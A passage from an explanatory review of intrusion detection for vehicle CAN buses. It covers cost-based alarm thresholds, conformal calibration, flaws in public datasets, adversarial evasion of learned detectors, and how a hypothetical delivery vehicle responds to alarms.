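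*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models a similar choice for detecting malicious employees with decoy files or systems. Requiring more evidence reduced false detections but delayed true ones. Requiring less evidence had the lower cost only in some of the cases where the model set the cost of attack damage at 100 and of a false detection at 10. As the relative cost of attack damage rose, the share of malicious employees caught by the lowest-cost set-up rose from 82% to 99.98%, and the share of harmless employees it flagged rose from 3% to 58%. When missed attacks do enough damage, a detector that flags most harmless employees can therefore be justified, at least if false detections really cost as little as assumed. For a vehicle, the estimated harm of a needless stop has to include the risk of a collision.

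The consequences of missed attacks and false alarms can also change during the day. Ghafouri and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the threshold and strikes when an attack would do the most damage. They propose a lower threshold at critical times and a higher one at other times, with a penalty for each change to limit how often the threshold moves. In their simulations of a water network, this led to lower losses than a fixed threshold. The delivery vehicle could use a lower threshold near a school and a higher one while parked at the depot.

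If the detector gives a probability of attack, the costs lead directly to a threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which is about security analysts' alerts, gives the formula:

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If a stop costs $20 and each second of attack costs $10,000, the threshold t* is about 0.002, so the vehicle should stop if the probability of an attack is at least 1 in 500. An alarm with a 1 in 2,900 chance of being real is below this threshold.

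This works only if the probability is calibrated, so that about nine in ten cases scored 0.9 are attacks. A classifier's probabilities reflect how common attacks were in its training data. If a classifier is well calibrated on data in which 3.2% of observations are attacks, as in Hossain and Moriano's test, a score of 0.9 would correspond to only about a 1 in 10,600 chance of an attack at the delivery vehicle's base rate.

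### Calibrating on normal driving

Designers often raise an anomaly detector's threshold until a sample of recorded normal traffic sets off no alarms, as Khandelwal and Shreejith did with 150 blocks. *Real-Time Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System for Automotive Controller Area Network on FPGAs* (2024) used 1,000 blocks, but even that sample cannot reliably rule out a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 259 false alarms a day at one decision a second.

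Conformal prediction is a more systematic way to use such recordings. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the basic version. Engineers divide recordings of normal behaviour in two, train the detector on one part and use it to score the other, called the calibration set. In service, the guard compares each new score with the calibration scores:

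p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (n + 1)

If the number of calibration scores, n, is 999 and four of them are at least as high as the new score, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The guard raises an alarm when p is no greater than a chosen limit, α. The probability that a normal observation triggers an alarm is then at most α, however good or bad the underlying model is.

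With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a rate of 1 in 864,000 requires at least 863,999 scores. The delivery vehicle would need about 30 working days of attack-free driving to collect them, in addition to the training data.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so the set they actually have could give a false alarm rate above the limit. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a correction that makes the limit hold for the actual set with a chosen confidence, such as 90%, but it makes the detector less sensitive. Neither version of the guarantee limits the miss rate, so a detector can meet its false alarm limit and still catch almost nothing.

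*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes related methods that can limit the miss rate instead. To use them for intrusion detection, engineers would need recorded attacks that resemble future ones, but attackers have strong reason to change tactics.

The basic guarantee also requires the calibration and new observations to be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. Driving data violate this requirement. Consecutive seconds resemble each other, so 30 days of driving contain far fewer than 864,000 independent observations. Conditions also change, for example when the first snow falls. Engineers can give more weight to the calibration data that most resemble current conditions, but this cannot help with snow if the calibration data include none.

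The pandemic caused such a change in March 2020, when readings from Melbourne's pedestrian counters collapsed without any attack. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on these counters in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*. A fixed conformal threshold flagged 68% of the hours in the first month and took 88 days to recover. A threshold that kept adjusting to recent errors flagged 42% and recovered in 19 days, but this kind of threshold may also adjust to a slow attack.

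The guard can also use conformal p-values instead of counting consecutive alarms. In one method that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe, the guard keeps a running value M, which starts at 1, and multiplies it at each decision by ε × p^(ε − 1), where p is the current p-value and ε is a setting between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 multiplies M by about 16, while a p-value of 1 halves it. Two p-values of 0.001 in a row raise M from 1 to 250.

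If the p-values remain valid throughout, the chance that M ever reaches 100 without a change in behaviour is at most 1%. Several moderately unusual readings can add up to an alarm even if none would trigger one alone. But M shrinks during normal driving, which delays the response to a later attack, so some versions reset M.

### Faults that look like attacks

An alarm may correctly signal a problem that is not an attack. Suppose the delivery vehicle's wheel-speed sensor develops a fault once in 50 working days, and an intruder falsifies its readings once in 1,000. If both produce the same low reading, about 95% of these alarms come from faults, and a more sensitive threshold cannot separate the two causes.

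Other evidence can help distinguish an attack from a fault. Suppose someone opened a diagnostic session on the wheel-speed controller just before the reading changed, and the guard logged it. If this happens before half of attacks but only 0.5% of faults, it is 100 times as likely with an attack, which changes the odds from 20 to 1 in favour of a fault to 5 to 1 in favour of an attack. An intruder who knows about this check may be able to avoid opening a session, or may falsify the readings gradually so that they look like wear.

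Waiting for more evidence can also help, if the delay does little harm. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulates software that estimates the likely cause of each sensor deviation and then chooses the cheapest response. Waiting six hours before deciding was cheapest in 113 of 144 combinations of costs and attack frequencies, but this comparison assigned no cost to waiting. Deciding immediately became better if each hour of an ongoing attack did damage worth more than about 0.4 to 0.8% of the cost of a missed attack.

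Six hours is most of the delivery vehicle's working day, so the vehicle would have to respond first and leave the control centre to find the cause. A loose sensor would normally trigger alarms on one vehicle, while snow would trigger them across the city, but a malicious software update could also affect the whole fleet at once. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in Melbourne, where the first days of the pandemic looked just like a coordinated attack on the counters.

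## Testing the detector, including against attackers who adapt

An alarm threshold is only as good as the tests used to estimate its false alarm and miss rates. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis Survey of IDS/IPS Techniques* (Al Shojaa and Al Soufy, 2026) lists ten representative studies with accuracies between 94% and 99.5%, though many of the studies it reviewed gave no sample size.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, explained why learned detectors scored well in the laboratory but were rarely used on office networks. Learning algorithms are best at recognising things that resemble their training examples, but an intrusion detector may have to detect an attack unlike any it has seen. Errors are also more serious than in product recommendations, normal traffic varies enormously, and researchers had little realistic public data to test on. Sommer and Paxson advised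 researchers to find out why a detector raises its alarms, including the correct ones, because it can be right for an irrelevant reason. Comparisons from 2026 show much the same problems on vehicles.

The operator of the delivery vehicle could test a detector in four steps, each harder than the one before:

1. Run it on drives and vehicles that supplied no training data.
2. Try types of attack that were absent from training.
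3. Carry out real attacks on a moving vehicle.
4. Let someone who knows the detector try to get past it.

Many published detectors have not passed even the first step.

### Why published scores are so high

Few researchers have a car they can safely attack, so most rely on a handful of public recordings. The most widely used set is Car Hacking, on which Khandelwal and Shreejith trained their classifier. Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant (2026) report in *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* that a simple rule gets an F1 score above 99% on every attack in this set. The rule looks for a message type the car does not normally use, a type that dominates the traffic, or a payload byte that never changes. A learned detector that gets the same score on Car Hacking has therefore not been shown to be better than a few lines of code.

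*A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data* (Verma, Bridges and colleagues, 2024) exam
ined six public datasets and found serious limitations in all of them. The first version of that review, *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020), reports that in the Car Hacking dataset, someone was driving the car during the normal recordings but not during the attacks, so a detector trained on the normal recordings might raise an alarm simply because the car is parked. Three of the four attack recordings also contain a silence of roughly 3,000 seconds after the last attack, probably because the bus had gone into standby.

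Other datasets contain attacks that researchers simulated by editing recorded traffic. For one set, a team added messages to traffic from an Opel and a Renault and adjusted the timestamps by hand. On a real bus, an extra message delays others according to their priority, and hand editing does not reproduce these delays properly. Researchers also cannot check whether the car would have reacted to the edited messages. Verma and colleagues cite an older survey of 17 papers, only six of which had tested their detectors on real attacks in real traffic.

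The choice of score can also make a detector look better than it is. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* compares five detectors on seven datasets. On one dataset, a detector that learns which message values usually occur together had an F1 score of 79.6%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless traffic let through, was only 50%, the same as if it had always raised an alarm. The F1 score was high only because about two-thirds of the test data were attacks.

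While preparing that comparison, the researchers also found a simpler error. A widely cited paper had apparently swapped its counts of correctly flagged attacks and correctly passed harmless messages, which made its results look much better than they were. The paper's authors confirmed the mistake.

### Drives and vehicles not used in training

Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training, so the detector can partly memorise the answers. A common cause is shuffling. If engineers record the delivery vehicle's messages for a week, shuffle them and set aside 30% for testing, nearly every test message will closely resemble a training message sent a few milliseconds earlier on the same street. The test then measures how well the detector recognises traffic from the week it was trained on.

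Hossain and Moriano split their data this way. Their recordings include an attack that repeatedly sends the same four false wheel speeds, so copies of the same forged message probably ended up on both sides of the split. All five of their classifiers had F1 scores of at least 99.9% on that attack, but a table of known forged messages might have done as well.

To avoid this, the operator should keep whole days together and test on enough days that come after the training period. If a detector raises no false alarm in *n* independent decisions, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To support the target of one false alarm in 864,000 decisions, the delivery vehicle would need about 2.6 million decisions without a false alarm, or 90 working days. Real decisions are not independent, so it would need more days than that. One of the public datasets has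 only 60 to 90 seconds of normal traffic per car.

A second vehicle is a harder test. Hegde and colleagues built a detector that compares each message type with its own history. For each type, it calculates 14 statistics over a sliding window, such as the average gap between messages and how much the payload varies. It then subtracts that type's normal average from each statistic and divides by the normal standard deviation, so a gap that is ordinary for one message type can look strange for another.

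The detector flagged all the harmless traffic when it was run on recordings from other datasets without adjustment. The result depended heavily on how many message types the cars had in common. Between a Hyundai Sonata and a Kia Soul, which share 22 message types, the detector still caught 94% to 98% of attacks but flagged 25% to 47% of harmless traffic. With a Chevrolet Spark, which shares only two or three types with the others, it flagged everything.

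Recalibrating on normal traffic from the new car brought F1 scores back to between 66% and 88% on most datasets, but only to 15% on one. Hegde and colleagues also tried a model that ignores message types, hoping it would transfer better. Its F1 score averaged 48% on familiar data and 14% on unfamiliar data.

A detector may work much better on one car than on another, even when it is trained on each separately. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* includes a controlled comparison, with the same attacks added to traffic from the Opel and the Renault. The detector that learns which values occur together had an F1 score of 30% on the Opel and 89% on the Renault. Another detector, which learns the usual order of message types, scored 99.9% on a Volvo dataset from its designers' own work but 23% on the Renault. Each of the five detectors did well on the data its designers had used, but their ranking changed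 from dataset to dataset. A September 2026 review, *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity*, also warns that a high score on one dataset may not carry over to another vehicle or operating condition.

Vehicles of one model in the delivery fleet should share all their message types, so a detector may transfer between them far better than from a Sonata to a Spark. The operator would still have to check this, preferably on vehicles with different mileage, tyres and software versions.

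### Attack types not seen in training

In *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) sorted published attacks on vehicles into 18 types and examined 53 detectors. They found that the detectors mostly concentrate on particular categories of attack. This is a reasonable way to design a detector, but a good result against one category is then weak evidence of how well the detector would perform against the others.

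*CAN We Trust Your Results?* reports that a detector that learns a boundary around normal traffic had an F1 score of 94.2% on flooding, in which an intruder swamps the bus with messages, but 2.7% on replayed copies of genuine messages. None of the three detectors in that part of the paper's comparison scored above 13.5% when an attack silenced a controller. These figures are optimistic for detectors that output a score, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the test data, which an operator facing a new attack could not do.

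Hegde and colleagues report an even sharper failure. After learning from the recording with forged engine-speed messages, their detector caught 99.9% of those messages but none of the forged gear messages. After learning from the gear recording, it caught 99.8% of the forged gear messages but only 0.1% of the engine-speed ones. They conclude that the model learns norms specific to each attack, but they also say they trained it only on normal traffic, so it should have learned nothing about either attack. A likelier explanation may be that the detector depends on quirks of each recording, in which case the problem is leakage rather than unfamiliar attacks, and the detector might also fail on a fifth recording of the same car.

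To test a detector on unfamiliar attacks, engineers can leave one attack type out of both training and threshold setting, measure how often the detector misses it, and repeat this for every type. The worst result is more useful than the average because an attacker can choose which type to use. Lampe and Meng (2023) designed the *can-train-and-test* dataset for this purpose. They carried out many of its nine attacks on the road, and the dataset covers four vehicles from two manufacturers.

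The operator should also include attacks that criminals have used. Althunayyan and colleagues describe the theft of security researcher Ian Tabor's Toyota RAV4. The thieves reached the CAN bus through wiring near a headlight, sent forged messages that unlocked the car and started the engine, and drove off without a key. A similar attack might target the delivery vehicle's cargo door. It would leave the vehicle's motion unchanged, so a detector exposed only to forged speeds and brake commands might well miss it.

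### Real attacks on a moving machine

Recordings of subtle, real attacks are scarce because the attacks are difficult and risky to carry out. Almost anyone can plug a device into a car and send messages, but researchers have to work out the secret message formats of that car model before they can replace a particular controller's messages or make a forged one do something specific. They also risk injuring someone or permanently damaging the car. If they succeed, they may have to tell the manufacturer before publishing, and may be sued when they publish.

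The best-known attempt to fill this gap is ROAD (Real ORNL Automotive Dynamometer), which Verma and colleagues recorded at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A dynamometer is a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. ROAD contains about three hours of normal traffic and half an hour of attacks, all from one car built in the mid-2010s. A person drove the car during every attack, and the team checked how each attack affected the car.

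Verma and colleagues tried to make their forged messages hard to detect. They sent only one forged message for each genuine one, and in several attacks they changed only the bits they needed to. When they forged the speeds of all four wheels, the accelerator stopped working, and in some cases the car had to be restarted before it worked normally again. Other attacks moved the speedometer to its maximum, lit an engine temperature warning, or stopped the reversing lights from matching the gear.

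ROAD also covers attacks without a doubled message count. For 13 of its 33 attack recordings, the team deleted the genuine messages from a real attack to imitate an intruder who has silenced the real controller. These are good simulations because the car received every message that remains and the team saw how it reacted. In four more recordings, the team had exploited a flaw that it reported to the manufacturer and did not publish. The car then sped up to a fixed speed and held it, whatever the driver did with the accelerator. These recordings contain no forged messages, so a detector can find the attack only by detecting that the car is not doing what its driver asks.

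ROAD reveals weaknesses that don't show up on easier datasets. In the 2026 comparison, a neural network that predicts signal values had an F1 score of 87.8% on a synthetic dataset but 15.6% on ROAD. According to the comparison, the network may have worked on the synthetic signals because they all behave alike, unlike those in a real car.

Hegde and colleagues did much better. Their detector caught 99.7% to 100% of attack windows on ROAD's five types of targeted attack, but only 34% when the forged messages were random. It also flagged 2% to 5.3% of harmless windows. At one decision a second, that would give the delivery vehicle about 580 to 1,500 false alarms a day. The test conditions were also favourable, because the detector's baseline for normal traffic came from the same recording, just before each attack began. In service, the baseline would have to come from earlier days.

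ROAD also has at most three recordings of each attack in its original form, apart from the accelerator flaw, although some recordings contain thousands of similar forged messages. The number of attacks matters more than the number of messages. A detector that missed 63% of such attacks would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. The team also removed diagnostic messages to protect the manufacturer, so researchers cannot use ROAD to test a rule that watches for diagnostic sessions.

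On rollers, the delivery vehicle's wheel sensors would measure 10 metres per second while its satellite receiver and laser scanner showed it standing still, so a guard that compares these sensors would correctly raise an alarm. The operator could therefore use rollers to test detectors that read only the bus, but would need a closed track, with an independent way to stop the vehicle, to test checks on its motion. On the track, engineers can also measure how far the vehicle travels before the alarm.

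### Why a learned detector can be evaded

The attackers in all these tests ignored the detector. A more determined one would study it and shape the attack to evade it.

A detector's threshold sets a boundary between messages that raise an alarm and messages that do not. Training determines this boundary fairly well near the training examples, but elsewhere its position depends on how the model extrapolates. Eight payload bytes can take about 18 billion billion values, and Hossain and Moriano trained on 1.1 million messages, so training covered almost none of the possible values.

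Small changes can also add up. Suppose a detector raises an alarm at a score of 0.5, and a forged message scores 0.6. If a slight change to one payload byte lowers the score by 0.02, the message still raises an alarm, but eight such changes, one to each byte, lower the score to 0.44 and the message passes. A decision tree has a different weakness. Because it compares values with fixed cut-offs, moving a value from just above a cut-off to just below it may let a message pass.

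Researchers first studied this problem mostly with images, where the attacker has a lot of freedom. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly, and a person will still see the same stop sign. An intruder on a vehicle's bus has less freedom, because the receiving controller has to accept each message's type and length. Some messages also carry a counter or a checksum that has to be correct. If the detector reads windows of messages, each forged message also has to fit with the ones before it.

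Above all, the altered message must still do what the intruder wants. Suppose a delivery vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, and the intruder reports a speed of 6 to make it speed up. If the detector raises an alarm at any reported speed of 9.8 or below, the intruder can evade it by reporting a speed just above 9.8, but the vehicle will then hardly react. An evasion test that doesn't check whether the altered message still has the intended effect may therefore exaggerate the danger.

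### The 2026 evaluation of CAN detectors

Hossain and Moriano measured evasion on ROAD with the same five classifiers: a decision tree, three models that combine many trees (random forest, extra trees and XGBoost) and a neural network. Each model classified one message at a time using only its eight payload bytes, without the message type or the timing.

Hossain and Moriano assumed an attacker who can send messages on the bus, has complete knowledge of the neural network, and makes small changes to payload bytes but not to the message type or length. They designed the changes to fool the neural network and then tried the same altered messages on the tree models. The results for the tree models therefore show how they perform against an attacker who knows a different detector from the one in service.

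The table gives the share of forged messages that each detector missed, before and after the strongest alterations.

| Detector | Random messages | Speedometer at maximum | Reversing lights forced on | Reversing lights forced off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0% → 31% | 3% → 45% | 2% → 95% | 43% → 95% |
| Random forest | 0% → 33% | 3% → 53% | 2% → 93% | 44% → 99.7% |
| Extra trees | 0% → 0% | 3% → 19% | 2% → 50% | 43% → 99.7% |
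| XGBoost | 0% → 51% | 3% → 50% | 2% → 93% | 43% → 99% |
| Neural network | 2% → 4% | 25% → 21% | 11% → 46% | 63% → 86% |

The sets of messages before and after alteration were not always the same size, so small differences mean little, but most of the differences are not small. Weaker alterations had much less effect and often left the miss rate roughly unchanged.

Hossain and Moriano also altered harmless messages to see whether an attacker could cause false alarms, which was much harder. Before the alterations, no detector flagged more than about 0.4% of harmless messages in any recording. Afterwards, the highest rate was 1.8%.

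A miss rate of 95% would be worse for the delivery vehicle than it may seem, because the few alarms an attack still triggers could be lost among the false ones. If a bus carries 2,000 messages a second and a decision tree wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones, as Hossain and Moriano's did, the guard receives about four false alarms a second and has to detect an attack as a rise above that level. An intruder who sends 100 forged messages a second adds about 98 alarms a second if the tree misses 2% of them, which is an obvious rise. If the tree misses 95%, the intruder adds only five, and the attack is much harder to tell from a second with more false alarms than usual.

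Two of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its results. It describes extra trees as the most robust model, with miss rates generally below 60%, but that model missed 99.7% of altered messages that forced the reversing lights off. The paper also says that the alterations fully compromised the neural network in some cases, referring to the false engine temperature, where the network missed all six altered messages. But the network had also missed all 88 original messages, so the alterations could not have raised its miss rate.

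The main uncertainty is whether the altered messages would still work as attacks. Hossain and Moriano kept each byte within its valid range but say they did not guarantee that the message kept its meaning. The reversing-light attacks depend on a single bit, which even a small change to the byte could flip back. Some of the messages the detectors missed may therefore have been harmless. However, an attacker who designed the alterations for one of the tree models might evade detection more often than these figures suggest. Altering the forged wheel-speed messages produced no valid messages, so that test provides no evidence about evasion.

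### What three defences recover

There is little evidence on defences for vehicle detectors. Hossain and Moriano leave them to future work, and *CAN We Trust Your Results?* calls testing against adaptive attackers an open problem that has received little attention. The benefits and drawbacks below are partly estimates from related results.

The most direct defence is to train on altered examples. Engineers alter attack messages so that they evade the current model, label them as attacks, add them to the training data and retrain the model. The best-known measurements are old and come from images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2018), this kind of training raised a network's accuracy on strongly altered pictures from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%.

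The numbers will probably differ on a CAN bus, but a similar trade-off would be bad for the delivery vehicle, where one extra false alarm per 1,000 decisions already means about 29 more a day. The labels are also less certain than with images. If an alteration makes a forged message harmless, training on it teaches the detector to flag harmless traffic. Engineers should therefore keep only altered messages that still affect a test vehicle, which makes examples harder to collect. Training on altered messages adds no computing time on the vehicle, but engineers have to attack the retrained model with new alterations, since it may have learned to resist only the old ones.

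Combining detectors that use different inputs looks more promising, at least against forged messages sent alongside genuine ones. Hossain and Moriano's attacker changed only payloads. In the recordings they used, the real controller was still transmitting, so each targeted message type appeared about twice as often as usual. A detector that counts messages should catch this whatever the payloads contain, but not if the intruder has silenced or reprogrammed the real controller.

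The drawback is that false alarms add up. Hegde and colleagues measured this when they tried to fix their detector's failure to catch flooding. They added a second set of inputs describing the last 200 messages of all types together. The F1 score on flooding rose from 2% to 50%, but the detector now flagged between 24% and 67% of harmless traffic. The added inputs also failed to detect, to any statistically significant degree, attacks that changed gradually. A simple limit on the total number of messages might have caught the flooding with far fewer false alarms.

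Combined detectors also need to miss different attacks. The three detectors that did badly against silenced controllers in the 2026 comparison would probably still do badly if combined. An alarm for overdue messages would catch those attacks with almost no computing. Before adding a detector, engineers can list which attacks each one misses and check that the lists differ.

Physical checks make the attacker satisfy a constraint that does not come from training data. For example, altering the messages was most effective at hiding the attack that forces the reversing lights off, with miss rates between 86% and 99.7%. But the lights should be on whenever the car is in reverse, and a one-line rule could compare the lights with the gear. Changing the other bits of the message would not get around this rule. The attacker would also have to falsify the gear signal, which other controllers use. Comparing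 the accelerator pedal with the car's speed could similarly reveal the attack in ROAD that involves no forged messages.

Such rules need the manufacturer's message formats. Checks on motion also raise false alarms when conditions change, and they limit the deviation an undetected attacker can cause but don't prevent it. No one has tried Hossain and Moriano's altered messages against a check of this kind, so how much it would recover in practice is unknown.

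The operator could give a test team full knowledge of the detectors, rules and thresholds, and ask it to move the vehicle as far off course as possible without raising an alarm. The test should report the distance off course in metres rather than a miss rate. A miss rate would count an undetected altered message as a success for the attacker even if it had no effect, so the operator might spend money defending against harmless messages.

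## Deciding what the machine does after an alarm

An alarm protects people only if the guard responds usefully. Its response can range from logging the alarm to stopping the vehicle in the road. The more a response interferes with driving, the more harm it can do when the alarm is false, so the guard needs stronger evidence before using it.

### From a log entry to a stop

*REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) lists 33 possible responses collected from research on cars and office networks. For the delivery vehicle, most fall into six groups: recording, notifying, ignoring a sensor, isolating a component, restoring software and entering a safe state.

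Recording the messages and sensor readings around an alarm uses only storage, so the guard can do it even on very weak evidence. Such records would have helped Chrysler, since the attacks on the Jeep left almost no forensic trace. Notifying the control centre requires somewhat stronger evidence, because analysts have limited time. If each vehicle raises 29 false alarms a day, a fleet of a hundred would send the analysts 2,900 a day.

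The guard must identify which sensor is wrong before it can ignore it. If the satellite position jumps 50 metres while the wheels and the laser scanner still agree, the vehicle can reasonably navigate without satellites for a while. If only two sensors are working and they disagree, the guard can detect a fault but has no good way to identify which sensor is wrong.

Discarding a genuine message can be as dangerous as acting on a forged one. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, discusses the safety messages that connected vehicles broadcast ten times a second. A forged emergency-braking alert can make a car brake for no reason, but a car that discards a genuine alert may hit something. In Medam's design, the car has 10 milliseconds to accept a message, drop it, hold it while driving on a cautious assumption, or pass it to a roadside computer. The car drops a message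 outright only for a clear violation, such as an expired timestamp. The roadside computer accepts a suspicious alert if at least one other vehicle has observed the hazard, and otherwise drops it. Medam reports no experiments, and this rule would drop a genuine alert that looked suspicious if only the sender had seen the hazard, such as a child stepping into the road.

Isolating a component means blocking its messages, so the guard should first identify the source of the intrusion with fair confidence. If it blocks the cellular modem, the delivery vehicle loses contact with the control centre. The vehicle can manage without that contact for a few minutes, but it needs its steering controller whenever it is moving.

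The guard can also restore software that an intruder has changed. Tsai and colleagues tested this on the QCar, the small self-driving car whose camera they also blinded. They altered the car's object-recognition files while it was driving. When a file's digital fingerprint no longer matched the trusted one, the car switched to a backup version of the software and restored the original files without making an emergency stop. In one run, detection took 0.030 seconds and restoration took 0.002 seconds. In another, the car stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the tampering, though it was moving at only about 0.33 metres per second.

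Detection could take much longer than that. The car checked its files every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, depending on the test, so a change made just after a check could go unnoticed for up to 5 seconds, or 50 metres at the delivery vehicle's full speed. A wrong fingerprint means the file has certainly changed, so the guard only has to find out whether someone authorised the change. However, the restored software will still contain whatever flaw let the intruder in.

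Entering a safe state interferes most, and for the delivery vehicle it usually means stopping. The order is only rough, since replacing a file in 2 milliseconds disturbs the vehicle less than cutting off its modem. Restarting a whole controller can take far longer, and an early version of the Secure Sentinel's in-line device needed up to a minute.

### Choosing a response by score

Hamad and colleagues also wrote a program that chooses among the responses. It first scores the intrusion's impact:

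I = S + F + O + P + E

The letters stand for safety, financial, operational and privacy impact, and for the environment, which in the prototype means the vehicle's speed. Each is 0, 1, 10 or 100, and engineers can weight each one. The program also scores each response's benefit and the harm it does to the system's availability and performance. One version picks the response with the greatest benefit among those whose harm score is lower than the intrusion's impact score. It then checks whether that response is possible, for example whether a spare sensor exists, and if not, takes the next best. Each response also has a stop condition, such as a time limit.

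Suppose an intruder forges brake commands on the delivery vehicle, and engineers score the intrusion as 100 for safety, 10 for finance, 10 for operation, 0 for privacy and 1 for speed, or 121 in total. The program may stop the vehicle if the stop has a lower score, such as 110. If the intruder is only copying camera footage, the intrusion might score 100 for privacy and 1 for speed, or 101 in total. The stop's score is now higher than the intrusion's, so the program would have to choose a milder response, such as blocking the modem.

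On a Raspberry Pi, the slowest version took about 30 milliseconds on average to choose a response, during which the delivery vehicle would travel 0.3 metres. Hamad and colleagues tested the program on two scenarios: altered images that fool the camera of a vehicle moving at 70 km/h, and a data leak in a parked car. The tests measured which responses the program chose and how fast, but not whether those responses would have stopped either attack.

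The scoring also has a serious gap, because it leaves out the physical danger a response can create. A sudden stop that causes a collision would count only as lost availability. Higher speed raises the intrusion's impact score, so the program accepts more drastic responses when they may be most dangerous. The program also assumes the detector is so reliable that false alarms need no special handling. An operator could use the same structure for the delivery vehicle, but would have to account for the risk each response poses to people nearby.

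### How far the vehicle travels before it stops

The stopping distance after an attack begins has two parts, the distance covered before detection and the distance covered while braking:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the detection delay and a the braking rate. At 10 m/s, with detection after 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the delivery vehicle travels 5 metres before detection and 10 metres while braking, or 15 metres in total. If detection takes 2 seconds, the total is 30 metres. Doubling the braking rate would shorten that by 5 metres, compared with 15 metres for detecting the attack 1.5 seconds sooner.

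The guard makes one decision a second, so a rule that requires three alarms in a row takes between 2 and 3 seconds to trigger even if the detector never misses. In the worst case, the vehicle travels 40 metres before stopping. It could instead start braking gently, at 2 m/s², after the first alarm and brake hard only after the third. By the third alarm it would have slowed to 6 m/s, and it would stop after about 30 metres. A false first alarm would cause a brief slowdown instead of a stop.

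### Why stopping is not always safe

A stopped vehicle can block a junction, a level crossing or an ambulance. A drone can't simply stop, and a two-legged robot falls over if the guard cuts power to its motors. In the highway test of the Jeep, the driver was in danger largely because the car lost drive in moving traffic, and a crude safe state would have roughly the same effect.

Hard braking also endangers whoever is behind. Suppose a driver follows the delivery vehicle at 10 m/s and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both vehicles brake at 5 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 15 metres to avoid a collision. If the delivery vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² instead, a gap of 4 metres is enough, but the delivery vehicle needs 25 metres to stop instead of 10. It is therefore better to brake gently when the road ahead is clear and hard when the intruder is steering the vehicle towards someone.

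These risks change how probable an attack must be before the guard should stop the machine. The earlier threshold of 1 in 500 applies if a needless stop costs only $20. If one needless stop in 10,000 also causes a $1 million accident, the average cost rises by $100 and the threshold rises to about 1 in 84. On a road where one needless stop in 1,000 causes such an accident, the threshold is about 1 in 11. The guard could therefore use a map to decide where the machine may stop and how much evidence of an attack it needs there.

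Pulling over to the kerb is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but it requires steering and a reliable view of the road. If the intruder controls the driving computer, the guard may be able to rely on little more than the brakes.

### A cruise control that brakes on an alarm

Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, connected a detector directly to the brakes and proved that, under certain assumptions, the car will not hit the vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it down when it gets too close to other traffic. The proof uses this formula for a safe gap:

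d = h × v + v² / (2a)

The first term is the distance the car covers during a reaction time h, and the second is its braking distance. The reaction time is typically 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. With h = 2 seconds and a braking deceleration a = 5 m/s², the safe gap at 10 m/s is 30 metres, the same as the delivery vehicle's stopping distance with a 2-second detection delay.

In the combined design, the detector's output S is 1 during an alarm and 0 otherwise. The commanded acceleration is:

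u = S × (−a) + (1 − S) × (normal cruise-control command)

The car therefore drives normally until an alarm, then brakes at rate a. Ben Othmane and colleagues considered replacing the suspicious speed reading with a predicted one, but rejected this because forged readings may arrive faster than genuine ones.

The proof has two steps. Suppose the gap is safe when the attack begins and the detector raises an alarm within h seconds. If the car does not speed up before the alarm, it covers at most h × v, the first part of the safe gap, so the second part is still left to brake in. As the car then slows, its braking distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap, so the gap never falls below the braking distance and the car does not collide.

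The argument is correct, but it depends on its assumptions, including when the alarm comes. If the alarm comes after 2.5 seconds instead of 2, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s towards a stationary van 30 metres ahead has only 5 metres left to brake and hits the van at about 7 m/s.

The assumption that the car does not speed up before detection is harder to accept, since making a vehicle speed up is an obvious aim for an attacker. Suppose the delivery vehicle is moving at 6 m/s, 15.6 metres behind a stationary van, which the formula counts as safe. An intruder makes it accelerate at 2 m/s². It would cover 16 metres in 2 seconds, so it hits the van at nearly 10 m/s just before the alarm, even though the alarm is on time. The paper's formal condition for detection also covers only reported speeds that are too high, but an intruder who makes the delivery vehicle speed up reports a speed that is too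 low.

Ben Othmane and colleagues assume a detector with perfect accuracy, which they acknowledge is not fully realistic. In their simulations, the time until a crash rose sharply once accuracy exceeded about 95%, and they note that published detectors commonly reach 97% to 99%. They plotted one run for each setting, though they saw little variation when they repeated runs. They did not test on a real car.

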